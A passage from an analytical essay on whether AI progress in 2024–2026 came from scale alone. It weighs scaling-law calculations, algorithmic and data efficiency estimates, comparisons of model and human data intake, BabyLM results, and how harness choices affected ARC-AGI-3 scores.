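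Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He says he finds the recent excitement about continual learning confusing, because learning in context was always the reason to scale these models. He sees reinforcement learning as a way to make them better at this. The disagreement is partly about what "continual learning" means. Pachocki counts any learning from new experience, whereas the critics count only learning that lasts after the context window has gone.

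Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is less sure. According to Transformer, he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

### Kaiser's test for a rival

Łukasz Kaiser, who co-invented the transformer and has worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, sets a demanding test for any replacement. Its results must improve faster than the transformer's as developers add computation, whether or not it starts out ahead. Suppose a rival begins with twice the transformer's error, but its error falls as the 0.2 power of computation while the transformer's falls as the 0.1 power. The rival catches up after about a thousandfold increase in computation and is better from then on.

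According to the local-optimum argument, a fair comparison between a new design and the transformer would cost as much as the industry has already spent on the transformer. Comparing how quickly the two improve with scale would cost less, because researchers can train both at several small sizes. They would still have to extrapolate, and the trends may change at larger sizes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that some reinforcement-learning methods that looked better on small budgets looked worse when extrapolated to large ones, which is a reason to compare rates of improvement as well as small-scale results.

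Comparisons between designs should measure the property in dispute. A design that keeps state well, for example, might do no better than others at predicting the next token of a web page.

Kaiser defends scaling with reservations. Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are* describes him as convinced that current methods have come far, and he reports that a coding agent has made his own research ten times more productive. But he is unsure whether transformers can generalise as people do.

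### Tasks that nobody can replay

Patel's main objection starts from the observation that models have improved much more slowly at computer use, meaning operating ordinary software and websites, than at coding. This is puzzling because it is easy to check whether a model has, for example, ordered the right item from a shop.

One of Patel's explanations is that a training task must also be replayable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software for a coding task, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Companies can build copies of popular websites for agents to practise on. This is slow work, although better coding models may soon do it for them.

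He concedes that computer use itself may soon be solved. Amodei said that scores on OSWorld, a test of it, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. But nobody can copy a court case, an election or the founding of a company. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun a trial with a different opening speech to find out whether the original speech lost it. A model that needs thousands of attempts cannot learn from a single defeat, as a good barrister does.

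Defenders of scaling reply that models can become good at law without practising it. Training on enough varied tasks should give them general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, that they can use anywhere. Amodei said that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. He gave 90% odds of reaching his "country of geniuses" within ten years, and his small remaining doubt about the method concerned tasks like planning a Mars mission or writing a novel.

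Pachocki gives a reason to expect the skills to transfer. A maths problem that takes a year to solve has a clear test at the end, but the solver has to work out what to do on the first day, much as a lawyer does with a new case. A model trained on long problems therefore has to learn to judge partial progress. This is the best reply to Patel because it explains how practice on tasks that can be replayed could teach the skill needed for tasks that can't. It doesn't cover skills specific to the courtroom, such as knowing when a jury has stopped listening.

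Patel suspects that transfer is weaker than this. Amodei had told him that models may do worse with long inputs if developers trained them on shorter ones. Patel asks why skill should carry over from office work to building a business if it does not carry over from short tasks to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he calls the general question an open empirical one.

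Training a small model on tasks whose answers a program can check can also improve it on tasks where that isn't possible. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion weights on 5,000 maths problems, using a program to check the answers. Its score on a coding test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the maths problems contained almost no programming. Its win rate in open-ended conversation, where another model judged the replies, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%.

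It also stopped early. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many fields, reached only 30.3% on the conversation test. Training on conversation directly, with replies scored by a reward model (a network trained on people's preferences), reached 61.2%. So training can work without a checkable answer if something else can score the attempt. Patel's point about replay still holds, because a reward model can score a chat reply immediately, but nobody can score a legal strategy that quickly with any confidence.

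Cheng and colleagues found that training a model on one skill can also make it worse at others. They trained two models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved one model's coding without improving everything else.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model tends to use. Suppose a model can answer a question by calculating, trying every case or looking for a precedent. Maths training rewards the first two. If a legal question looks enough like the maths problems for the tendency to carry over, the model will look for precedents less often and answer worse, even though it still can look for them. In their mathematical model, the trained model can stop using the right strategy altogether.

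The model's answers were consistent with this account. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches in a set of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, but the original model might have produced those approaches too with more attempts.

An experiment could decide between Patel and Amodei. A company would exclude whole fields, such as law and sales, from reinforcement learning and train a series of models on five, fifty and five hundred other fields. It would then test every model on the excluded fields and compare it with the base model they all started from, since pretraining already contains a great deal of law. The tests would need to be long pieces of work with real outcomes, such as contract negotiations or a year of running a small shop.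 If scores in the excluded fields kept rising as training covered more fields, Amodei would be right about transfer. If they levelled off while scores in the trained fields kept rising, as conversation did in Yin and colleagues' much smaller test, Patel would be right.

### What "most" concedes

Defenders of scaling say that a well-trained model will handle most conditions. A fixed model can't learn to handle the rest itself, so it depends on the outsourced learning that Dupoux and colleagues describe. Kriuk points out that building, aligning and operating a leading model in 2026 takes far more people than a narrow model did in 2016.

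The heavy use that lowers the training cost per session also increases the number of exceptions. If 99.9% of sessions are familiar, a billion sessions will include a million unfamiliar ones.

Long tasks are even harder. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if the errors are independent. It can do better by detecting its mistakes and recovering from them, but it is least likely to detect them in unfamiliar conditions.

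How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. A call centre can pass the occasional strange question to a person and still save money, but a driverless car that meets something strange at 100 kilometres an hour has no time to get help from one.

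## Whether recent gains came from scale alone

Defenders and critics of scaling both cite the progress of 2024 to 2026 as evidence. Defenders point to models that improved as companies spent more on training, while critics point out that researchers also changed the training methods. The two sides could agree on every fact about how companies built these models and still disagree about whether scale alone produced the gains, because they mean different things by "alone".

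### Three readings of "alone"

1. On the strict reading, developers keep the architecture and training method and increase only the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computation.
2. On the middle reading, developers may also add reinforcement learning, let the model reason for longer before it answers, and improve the training data.
3. On the loose reading, they may also give the model tools and memory files, or mix transformer layers with layers of another design.

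Suppose a company's 2023 model could not reconcile a set of accounts and its 2026 model can. The new model is somewhat larger, was trained on thousands of bookkeeping exercises with checkable totals, reasons for several minutes, and calculates in a spreadsheet. On the strict reading, scale alone did not produce the improvement. On the middle reading, scale produced all of it except the part due to the spreadsheet, and on the loose reading, scale produced all of it.

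The strict reading explains poorly how leading models improved, and the middle one explains it much better. The loose reading is hard to refute because it can be made to fit almost any success, which is a weakness. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make a related complaint about the idea that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as a model's error falls. They argue that this idea can't be falsified because it does not predict which abilities will appear or when. The loose reading does rule out one kind of model, one whose weights keep changing after release, which is the kind Sutton wants to build.

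The answer also depends on the date from which gains are counted. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was a new way to improve language models in 2024, and companies have since put far more computation into it. Someone counting from 2023 will therefore credit a new method with gains that someone counting from 2025 will credit to scale.

### Small models that beat larger ones

Hooker's main evidence against scale in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* is a pair of comparisons between small and much larger models. Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B does the same to BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many weights. Hooker had already made both comparisons in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which argues against regulating models by the computation used to train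 them.

Hooker argues that these are part of a trend. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the average daily best score among models with 13 billion weights or fewer rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Over the same period, more and more large models scored below the best small one. She credits better data and techniques that add little training computation, such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions.

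The usual objection, that a smaller model trained later on more and better data has still been scaled, is half right for Llama and Falcon. By their developers' figures, Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, over four times the 3.5 trillion used for Falcon 180B. But training computation grows roughly with weights times tokens, so Llama needed only about a fifth as much computation as Falcon.

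The extra text does not explain Llama's win either. With the constants fitted in the Chinchilla paper, the scaling law predicts an error of about 1.95 for Llama and 1.88 for Falcon, so Falcon should have been slightly better. The formula assumes that both models learned from equally good text by equally good methods, and presumably they did not. Hooker's example therefore holds up on the strict reading, but on the middle reading it is an ordinary case of scaling with better data.

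The comparison between Aya and BLOOM is weaker. Hooker's 2024 essay cites the Aya 23 paper as an example of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger, better one. Some of Aya's lead over BLOOM may therefore have come from a large model that the comparison leaves out.

Neither pair shows what a large model would do with the newer recipe. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) distinguishes a small model that is undertrained, and could match a larger one with more data, from one that could not match it even with unlimited data. To tell these apart, researchers have to hold the recipe fixed and vary the size.

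In 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used them to estimate how benchmark performance rises with pretraining computation. It then used that trend to predict how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given about ten times the pretraining computation. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the prediction. Increasing pretraining computation still improved performance, but developers had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement.

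### GPT-5's smaller training run

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training computation than its immediate predecessor. The organisation attributes the drop to a change in what the computation was used for.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made post-training much more useful, and Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied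 these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, time and high-quality practice data while competitors were gaining on it. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

This is good evidence against the strict reading, since the better model probably had the smaller training run. It fits the middle reading, because OpenAI was scaling post-training instead of pretraining. Epoch AI thought the saving in computation would be temporary. Post-training was growing so fast that tripling it would soon take about as much computation as tripling the whole training budget, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more computation than GPT-4.5.

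The estimate's exact figures are uncertain, and they cover only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total spending on research computation at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also found that most of OpenAI's 2024 computation went to experiments. GPT-5 may therefore have needed a smaller final run but more computation overall.

### How much computation better methods save

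Researchers often measure progress in methods by how much less training computation a model needs, each year, to reach the same level of ability. They call this algorithmic efficiency, although better data contributes to it too. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, collected the main estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and they disagree widely:

| Yearly gain | Range given | What it measures |
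|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Pretraining computation needed for a given level of ability, 2012–2023 |
| 6× | 1× to 50× | Training computation needed for a given score across many benchmarks |
| 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (author's forecast for the next year) | Least computation yet used to match a score that some model has already reached, 2023–2025 |

The highest figures come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, Scher tracked how quickly the minimum computation used to reach that score had fallen. The median rate was 16× a year and the weighted average was about 60×. These rates measure how fast other developers catch up, which should be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the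 leader's outputs.

The method is also fragile, giving a fall in training compute of about 2× a year at one score and about 30,000× at the next score down. A commenter added that later models do more reasoning when people use them, which moves some of the compute out of training. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in the exact figure and forecast 20× himself.

The estimate of 6× a year comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It depends on how much ability rises with computation when the method stays the same, which Ho and colleagues could measure for only three families of Llama models. Using one family gives 4× a year, and using another gives 20×. Ho's best guess is about 10×, with a range of 2× to 50×. All the estimates suggest that methods and data improved quickly, but none supports a precise rate.

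The Rosetta Stone figures allow a rough test of the strict reading. Epoch AI reports that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. On Ho and colleagues' scale, tripling computation with the same method adds about 0.18 units, and o3 scored 0.91 units above GPT-4. So computation alone explains perhaps a fifth of the gain, if the Llama figures apply to OpenAI's models.

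The other four fifths are hard to credit to better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with one innovation removed at a time and found that most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

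The largest gain came from the transformer. An older recurrent network needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the amount of computation used in 2023, the researchers could account for a gain of 3,360×. The switch to an early transformer contributed 352× of this, the Chinchilla balance of weights and data multiplied it by another 3.7, and everything else combined multiplied it by only about 2.6.

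Nobody can divide such a gain neatly between method and scale. The transformer's advantage grows with computation, so a company would have gained much less by adopting it on a small budget, and less by spending a large budget on recurrent networks. The baseline matters too. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential when measured against one older method and zero against another.

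The main weakness is that the models were small. The largest transformer had 29 million weights, and Ho calls the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude "heroic". *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling estimates based on small models unreliable.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data matters far more than most changes to the algorithms. He names reinforcement learning as the main exception but argues that it, too, depends on its datasets. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Patel's podcast, tested the idea for pretraining. The experimenters trained models on combinations of public model recipes and public text datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of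 12, while six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

That budget was tiny compared with those of leading models, and the test consisted of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. Small models may also benefit more from clean data because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality text. The article points out that much of the work on recipes went into making huge training runs possible, for example by keeping the arithmetic stable, and a small experiment cannot measure that. It also warns that most of the data gains came from filtering the same web crawl more carefully, which cannot continue indefinitely.

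### What the capabilities index can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The index can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

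Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. The faster rate is hard to reconcile with the expectation that progress would stall when growth in pretraining runs slowed.

The index contains no information about computation or methods, so it cannot explain the estimated acceleration. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 in the researchers' data was a reasoning model, which suggests that the new training method mattered. Yet the estimated acceleration began months before the first of these models. It may also be partly noise, since the researchers' detection method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none. And because the benchmarks lean towards maths and reasoning, a model could score higher on the index without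 remembering anything from one session to the next.

### The short lag of open models

In his essay on data for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel offers indirect evidence that data drives progress. He cites Epoch AI's finding that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by collecting a closed model's answers through its public interface, but they cannot copy training tricks that way. Patel reasons that rivals would take longer to catch up if the tricks accounted for most of the progress.

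A rival model that learns from a closed model's answers benefits from everything that went into them, including the closed model's size and training method. The short lag therefore shows that an ability is easy to pass on once a model has it, but it is much weaker evidence about how the first model acquired that ability.

Other possible explanations are that open developers publish their methods and that knowing a result is possible makes it easier to reach. Ho notes, citing Lambert, that distillation is not the whole reason Chinese models have kept up with American ones. A better test would compare rivals that used the same amount of computation, some with access to a leader's answers and some without.

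Even if Patel is right about data, scale still matters, because he says developers use computation to make much of the new data. Patel would count an extra year of reinforcement learning as better data, while Amodei would count it as more scaling, and it fits the middle reading either way.

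## Learning from little data

The amount of data a model needs in training is separate from the number of examples it needs within a session. A model that copies a house style from three invoices is learning from little data by any ordinary standard, but it can do so only because it first trained on trillions of tokens.

### What a person hears and what a model reads

In his June 2026 essay on data for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words or tokens by adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a millionfold.

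A million is the top of that range. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times what a person takes in, and 100 trillion would be 500,000 times. The ratios for models with published figures are also below a million. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists 300 billion training tokens for GPT-3 (about 1,500 times a person's intake), 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla (7,000 times) and 15 trillion for Llama-3 8B (75,000 times).

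These ratios compare how much data the learners received, but the learners did not acquire the same knowledge. No adult knows Portuguese case law, the interactions of every common drug and the plots of ten thousand films. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but somehow knows it more deeply, and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. Some of the trillions of tokens therefore go toward breadth, but it is hard to say how many.

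Breadth can't be the whole explanation, because models also need a lot of data for narrow skills. Patel says companies buy worked examples from at least hundreds of experts for each skill, even one as specific as polishing a Word document. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. The gap is even wider in robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not yet produced a robot that can do complex, open-ended work.

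Defenders of scaling respond to the comparison with human learning by arguing that evolution gave people a head start, that people take in far more than words, and that the brain is bigger than any model.

Patel answers the argument from evolution by saying that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of trained weights. He puts it at about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. His estimate is generous, since three billion DNA letters at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes. That is less than one bit for every 10,000 synapses, the connections between neurons.

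A small genome could still carry something valuable, such as a good rule for learning. Patel himself suggests that evolution found the right settings and objectives, and that the brain does the equivalent of training its weights within a lifetime. If so, evolution explains the gap, but in a way that supports critics of scaling, who say that current models lack a good enough way of learning. Patel adds that a head start from evolution would not explain why models that have finished pretraining need so much more data for each new skill, when an educated person can learn another programming language with little teaching.

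Counting sensory input narrows the gap more. Patel accepts that it might bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, leaving a difference of roughly a thousandfold. He doubts that this input matters much, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and deaf people who use only sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence that people could do without sensory input altogether, since a blind person still hears and touches and a deaf person still sees.

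### How much data extra weights can save

The reply based on brain size bears most directly on scaling, and it can be quantified. Patel counts 100 trillion synapses in the brain and about 5 trillion weights in a leading model. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight, the brain is 20 times larger. Larger models need less data to reach a given error, so perhaps a brain-sized model could learn from as little data as a person does.

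The calculation starts from the scaling law given earlier, which adds a size term, A / N^α, and a data term, B / D^β, to a fixed floor E, for N weights and D training tokens. Because training computation grows roughly with N times D, a developer with a fixed budget who wants 1% more weights has to accept about 1% fewer tokens. The extra weights shrink the size term by α% of itself, and the missing tokens raise the data term by β% of itself. At the best division of the budget these two effects cancel:

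α × (A / N^α) = β × (B / D^β)

If T is the data term, B / D^β, then the size term is (β/α) × T, and their sum is (1 + β/α) × T.

Now suppose the developer can have as many weights as he likes. The size term falls to zero, so the data term can grow to (1 + β/α) × T before the error is any worse than it was. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that gives this larger data term, then:

B / D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B / D^β

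D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports fitted exponents of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which give a saving of 1.82 raised to the power 3.57, or about 8.5 times. The saving does not depend on A, B, E or the starting size, so a small model and a huge one would save the same proportion. Patel, who rounds the figure to ten, concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether."

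The original fit had a flaw. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents make the saving slightly smaller:

| Fit | α | β | Data saved with unlimited weights | Data saved with 20 times the weights |
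|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5× | 4.5× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1× | 4.1× |

The last column shows the brain-sized model. A saving of four or five times is tiny beside the gap. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights would train on 100 trillion tokens. Even with unlimited weights, it would need about 12 trillion tokens to perform as well, roughly 60,000 times a person's share.

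The result depends on the starting point. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is optimal under the formula, to reduce running costs. Llama-3 8B, for example, trained on about 1,875 tokens per weight, so adding weights would help it much more. With the original constants, unlimited weights would cut the data it needs from 15 trillion tokens to about 190 billion, a factor of nearly 80. With the corrected constants, it would need about 90 billion. Both reductions are much larger than the factor of 8.5, but the model would still need several hundred times the data that a person gets.

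These estimates are uncertain because the original researchers fitted the formula to models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, so applying it to an unlimited number is a very long extrapolation. In their replication, Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the formula fits badly where tokens are scarce. Five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight had errors up to 70% higher than other runs with similar computation, and they left these runs out of their main fit. Adding weights without limit makes tokens scarcer per weight, so the ordinary recipe would probably save less than the formula predicts.

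Two other limits work in the opposite direction. The models in the original experiments saw only fresh text, whereas people reread, rehearse and rethink what they already know. The formula also predicts average error over every token, including birth dates and the names of minor footballers. A person can reason well without being good at predicting web pages, so a learner might need much less data to reason well than to reach a low average error.

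Gwern, an independent writer, builds on that possibility in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). He suggests giving a network far more weights than its data seem to warrant, then training it on a small, varied and heavily filtered collection with unusually large updates to the weights. He expects such a network to do badly for most of its training, remember few specifics and end up generalising as people do. This would explain why people forget most of what they read. Anyone with enough chips could test the idea by training models with trillions of weights for relatively few steps and checking their arithmetic. Gwern rates his idea "unlikely" to be right. If it is right, size matters a great deal, but only alongside a new way of training.

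### Training on a childhood's worth of words

Experiments on small collections of text are a better guide than extrapolation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examined how well models could learn from 200 million tokens, about what Patel's adult has taken in, given unlimited computation. Ordinary training fails here because a large model that rereads a small collection begins to memorise it. With stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising, the error kept falling towards a floor as the model grew. Training many models separately and combining their predictions lowered this floor.

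The best combination reached an error for which the baseline method would have needed 5.17 times as much data. The gain was larger in extra training on maths, where continued ordinary pretraining needed 17.5 times as much maths text as the researchers' methods. A single model an eighth of the size of the group could learn from it and keep 83% of the benefit of combining, so much of the extra computing was temporary.

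Most of this progress came from spending more computation on the same data, but even unlimited computation would not push the error below a floor. Multiplying the 5.17 by the scaling law's 8.5 gives only 44, and even that double-counts some of the benefit of extra weights.

BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child learns from. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) notes that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically use 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Entrants in the main track therefore train a model on at most 100 million words. The standard training set contains speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories, recorded conversations and encyclopaedia articles in simple English.

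Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some of these tiny models are now about as good at grammar as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table", and a model passes an item by giving the correct sentence the higher probability. The same models score below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tasks that need some understanding of a passage's meaning. Another entry tested whether models notice when a speaker is being evasive or saying too much, and models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

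Existing methods can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, so the extra data that large models use goes toward something else. This supports the view that large models need some of that extra data because they cover so many subjects. But understanding a passage isn't specialist knowledge like Portuguese case law, and a ten-year-old can do it after encountering fewer words than a large model.

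The organisers found no strong link between computation and score in the text-only tracks, but this is weak evidence against scaling because they had capped the number of words a model could see, counting repeats. They set the cap because teams that had the computing power for more passes through the data had done better in 2024. Nobody in the 2025 main track beat the previous year's winning model. The track that added pictures drew one entry, which lost to the organisers' own baselines, so nobody in the competition has yet shown that training on images reduces the number of words a model needs. The organisers think the supplied image data may be partly to blame.

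The fourth competition, in 2026, moved beyond English (*BabyLM Turns 4*, 2026). In early May, the best posted scores on grammar tests where guessing would get 50% were about 81% in English, 82% in Dutch and 79% in Chinese (*Right Tool, Right Job*, 2026). Edman and Fraser later took first place in the multilingual track with a score 11 points above their baseline (*Qwenfant*, 2026). They used a larger model, a vocabulary of single characters, and text that a large language model had summarised and translated from the official English collection.

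Using a larger model helped when the amount of data was limited, which is a small point in favour of scale. The rewritten text makes the result harder to compare with a child's learning. A model trained on trillions of tokens selected what to keep in each passage, so some of what it had learned may have reached the small model without being reflected in the word count.

### Inferring a rule within a session

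Charpentier and colleagues also found that training on 100 million words was not enough for models to learn reliably from examples in the context window. They cite earlier research in which the components needed for this, called induction heads, developed only after a model had seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times as much language as a person encounters in a lifetime. With current methods, a model needs a lot of training data before it can learn from little data within a session.

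An induction head is a part of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more probable. If a contract contains the phrase "Clause 14 (Demurrage)", the model will probably complete the next "Clause 14 (" with "Demurrage", even if the contract was not in its training data. An induction head only copies, but larger models do something more general.

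Suppose a user types 3 → 10, 5 → 26 and 7 → 50, then asks what 9 gives. The first pair fits adding seven, tripling and adding one, and squaring and adding one. Of these rules, only squaring and adding one fits the other two pairs, so the answer is 82. A model can sometimes do this in a single step. A model that reasons before answering can also write out candidate rules and check each against the pairs, using more computation to get more from the same three examples.

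Both methods work only if the right rule is among the candidates, which come from training. Three examples are enough to choose between rules a learner already finds natural, but would not be enough to teach squaring to someone who had never learned multiplication. People have the same limitation, so the question is how unfamiliar a rule can be before a model needs many more examples than a person does.

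### Puzzles without instructions

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which began in 2019, try to measure how well a system learns from little data. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the series as aiming for puzzles that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

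According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most systems scored below 20% on the first version of ARC-AGI until 2024. After OpenAI's o3 model did well on it, the organisers released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format but harder combinations of rules. That year, 1,455 teams entered the competition, and the winner scored 24%. Entrants had limited computation, so 24% was not an upper limit for large commercial models.

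ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that the player has to explore without instructions or a stated objective (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player has to learn how the game works, figure out what counts as winning, and plan a way to win. The score depends on how many moves this takes compared with a human baseline, so it measures how much experience a learner needs.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. They took the median number of moves on each level among the people who completed it. A typical person may score below 100% even though people can solve every game, because the median leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the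 published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.4% and 7.8%. In September 2026, its GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions and 99.9% under different ones.

The conditions differ in the harness, the program that passes each state of the game to the model and carries the model's moves back. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves it keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. It also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. Astra's scores varied with the harness and with how much it reasoned before each move:

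| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning in one harness than with maximum reasoning in the other. It also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%.

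OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, while investigating why Sol did badly at simple games. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed the same effect.

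The human testers kept their own thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter harness matches what they did more closely. The Standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies, though it measures a mixture of learning from few moves and writing good notes. The two scores differ by about 36 points at maximum effort, which means that a large part of apparent skill at learning within a session is the ability to retain what one has already worked out.

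At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games.

The comparison slightly favours Astra, because moves lower the score and thinking time does not. The organisers paid the testers for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game completed, which gave them a reason to finish quickly but not to save moves. For a tester, pressing a key to see what happened made more sense than stopping to think. Still, a model that needed thousands of attempts to learn a game could not get near this result by thinking longer.

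### Practice before the test

Whether Astra learned from little data depends on what it had already practised. The hidden games make memorising unlikely, but the format is public and anyone can play 25 sample games online. A company could build thousands of similar games and use them for reinforcement learning. Sutskever's heavily drilled student would also look like a quick learner in a contest full of new problems. Such practice would explain the rise from 0.4% to 62.7% within six months of the benchmark's release, but so would a general improvement in the model's ability to learn. Without the details of the training, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

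Astra's notes offer some evidence of general learning. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where the objects were and which moves had to happen in what order. In a separate test where it could also write programs, it wrote one to find its way through a maze, then added rules for combat and for guards that move, and checked its predictions against what it saw. Astra seems to have been working out an unfamiliar game, but the human testers had no such tools, and Astra may have picked up the habit through practice.

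The testers had prior practice too, so objecting to all such practice in machines would be unfair. The testers had spent decades with doors, keys and obstacles, and most had presumably played other games. The organisers restricted the games to this kind of basic knowledge so that people and machines would start with similar knowledge. A quick learner's performance falls less than a well-drilled learner's as tasks become less like anything they have practised.

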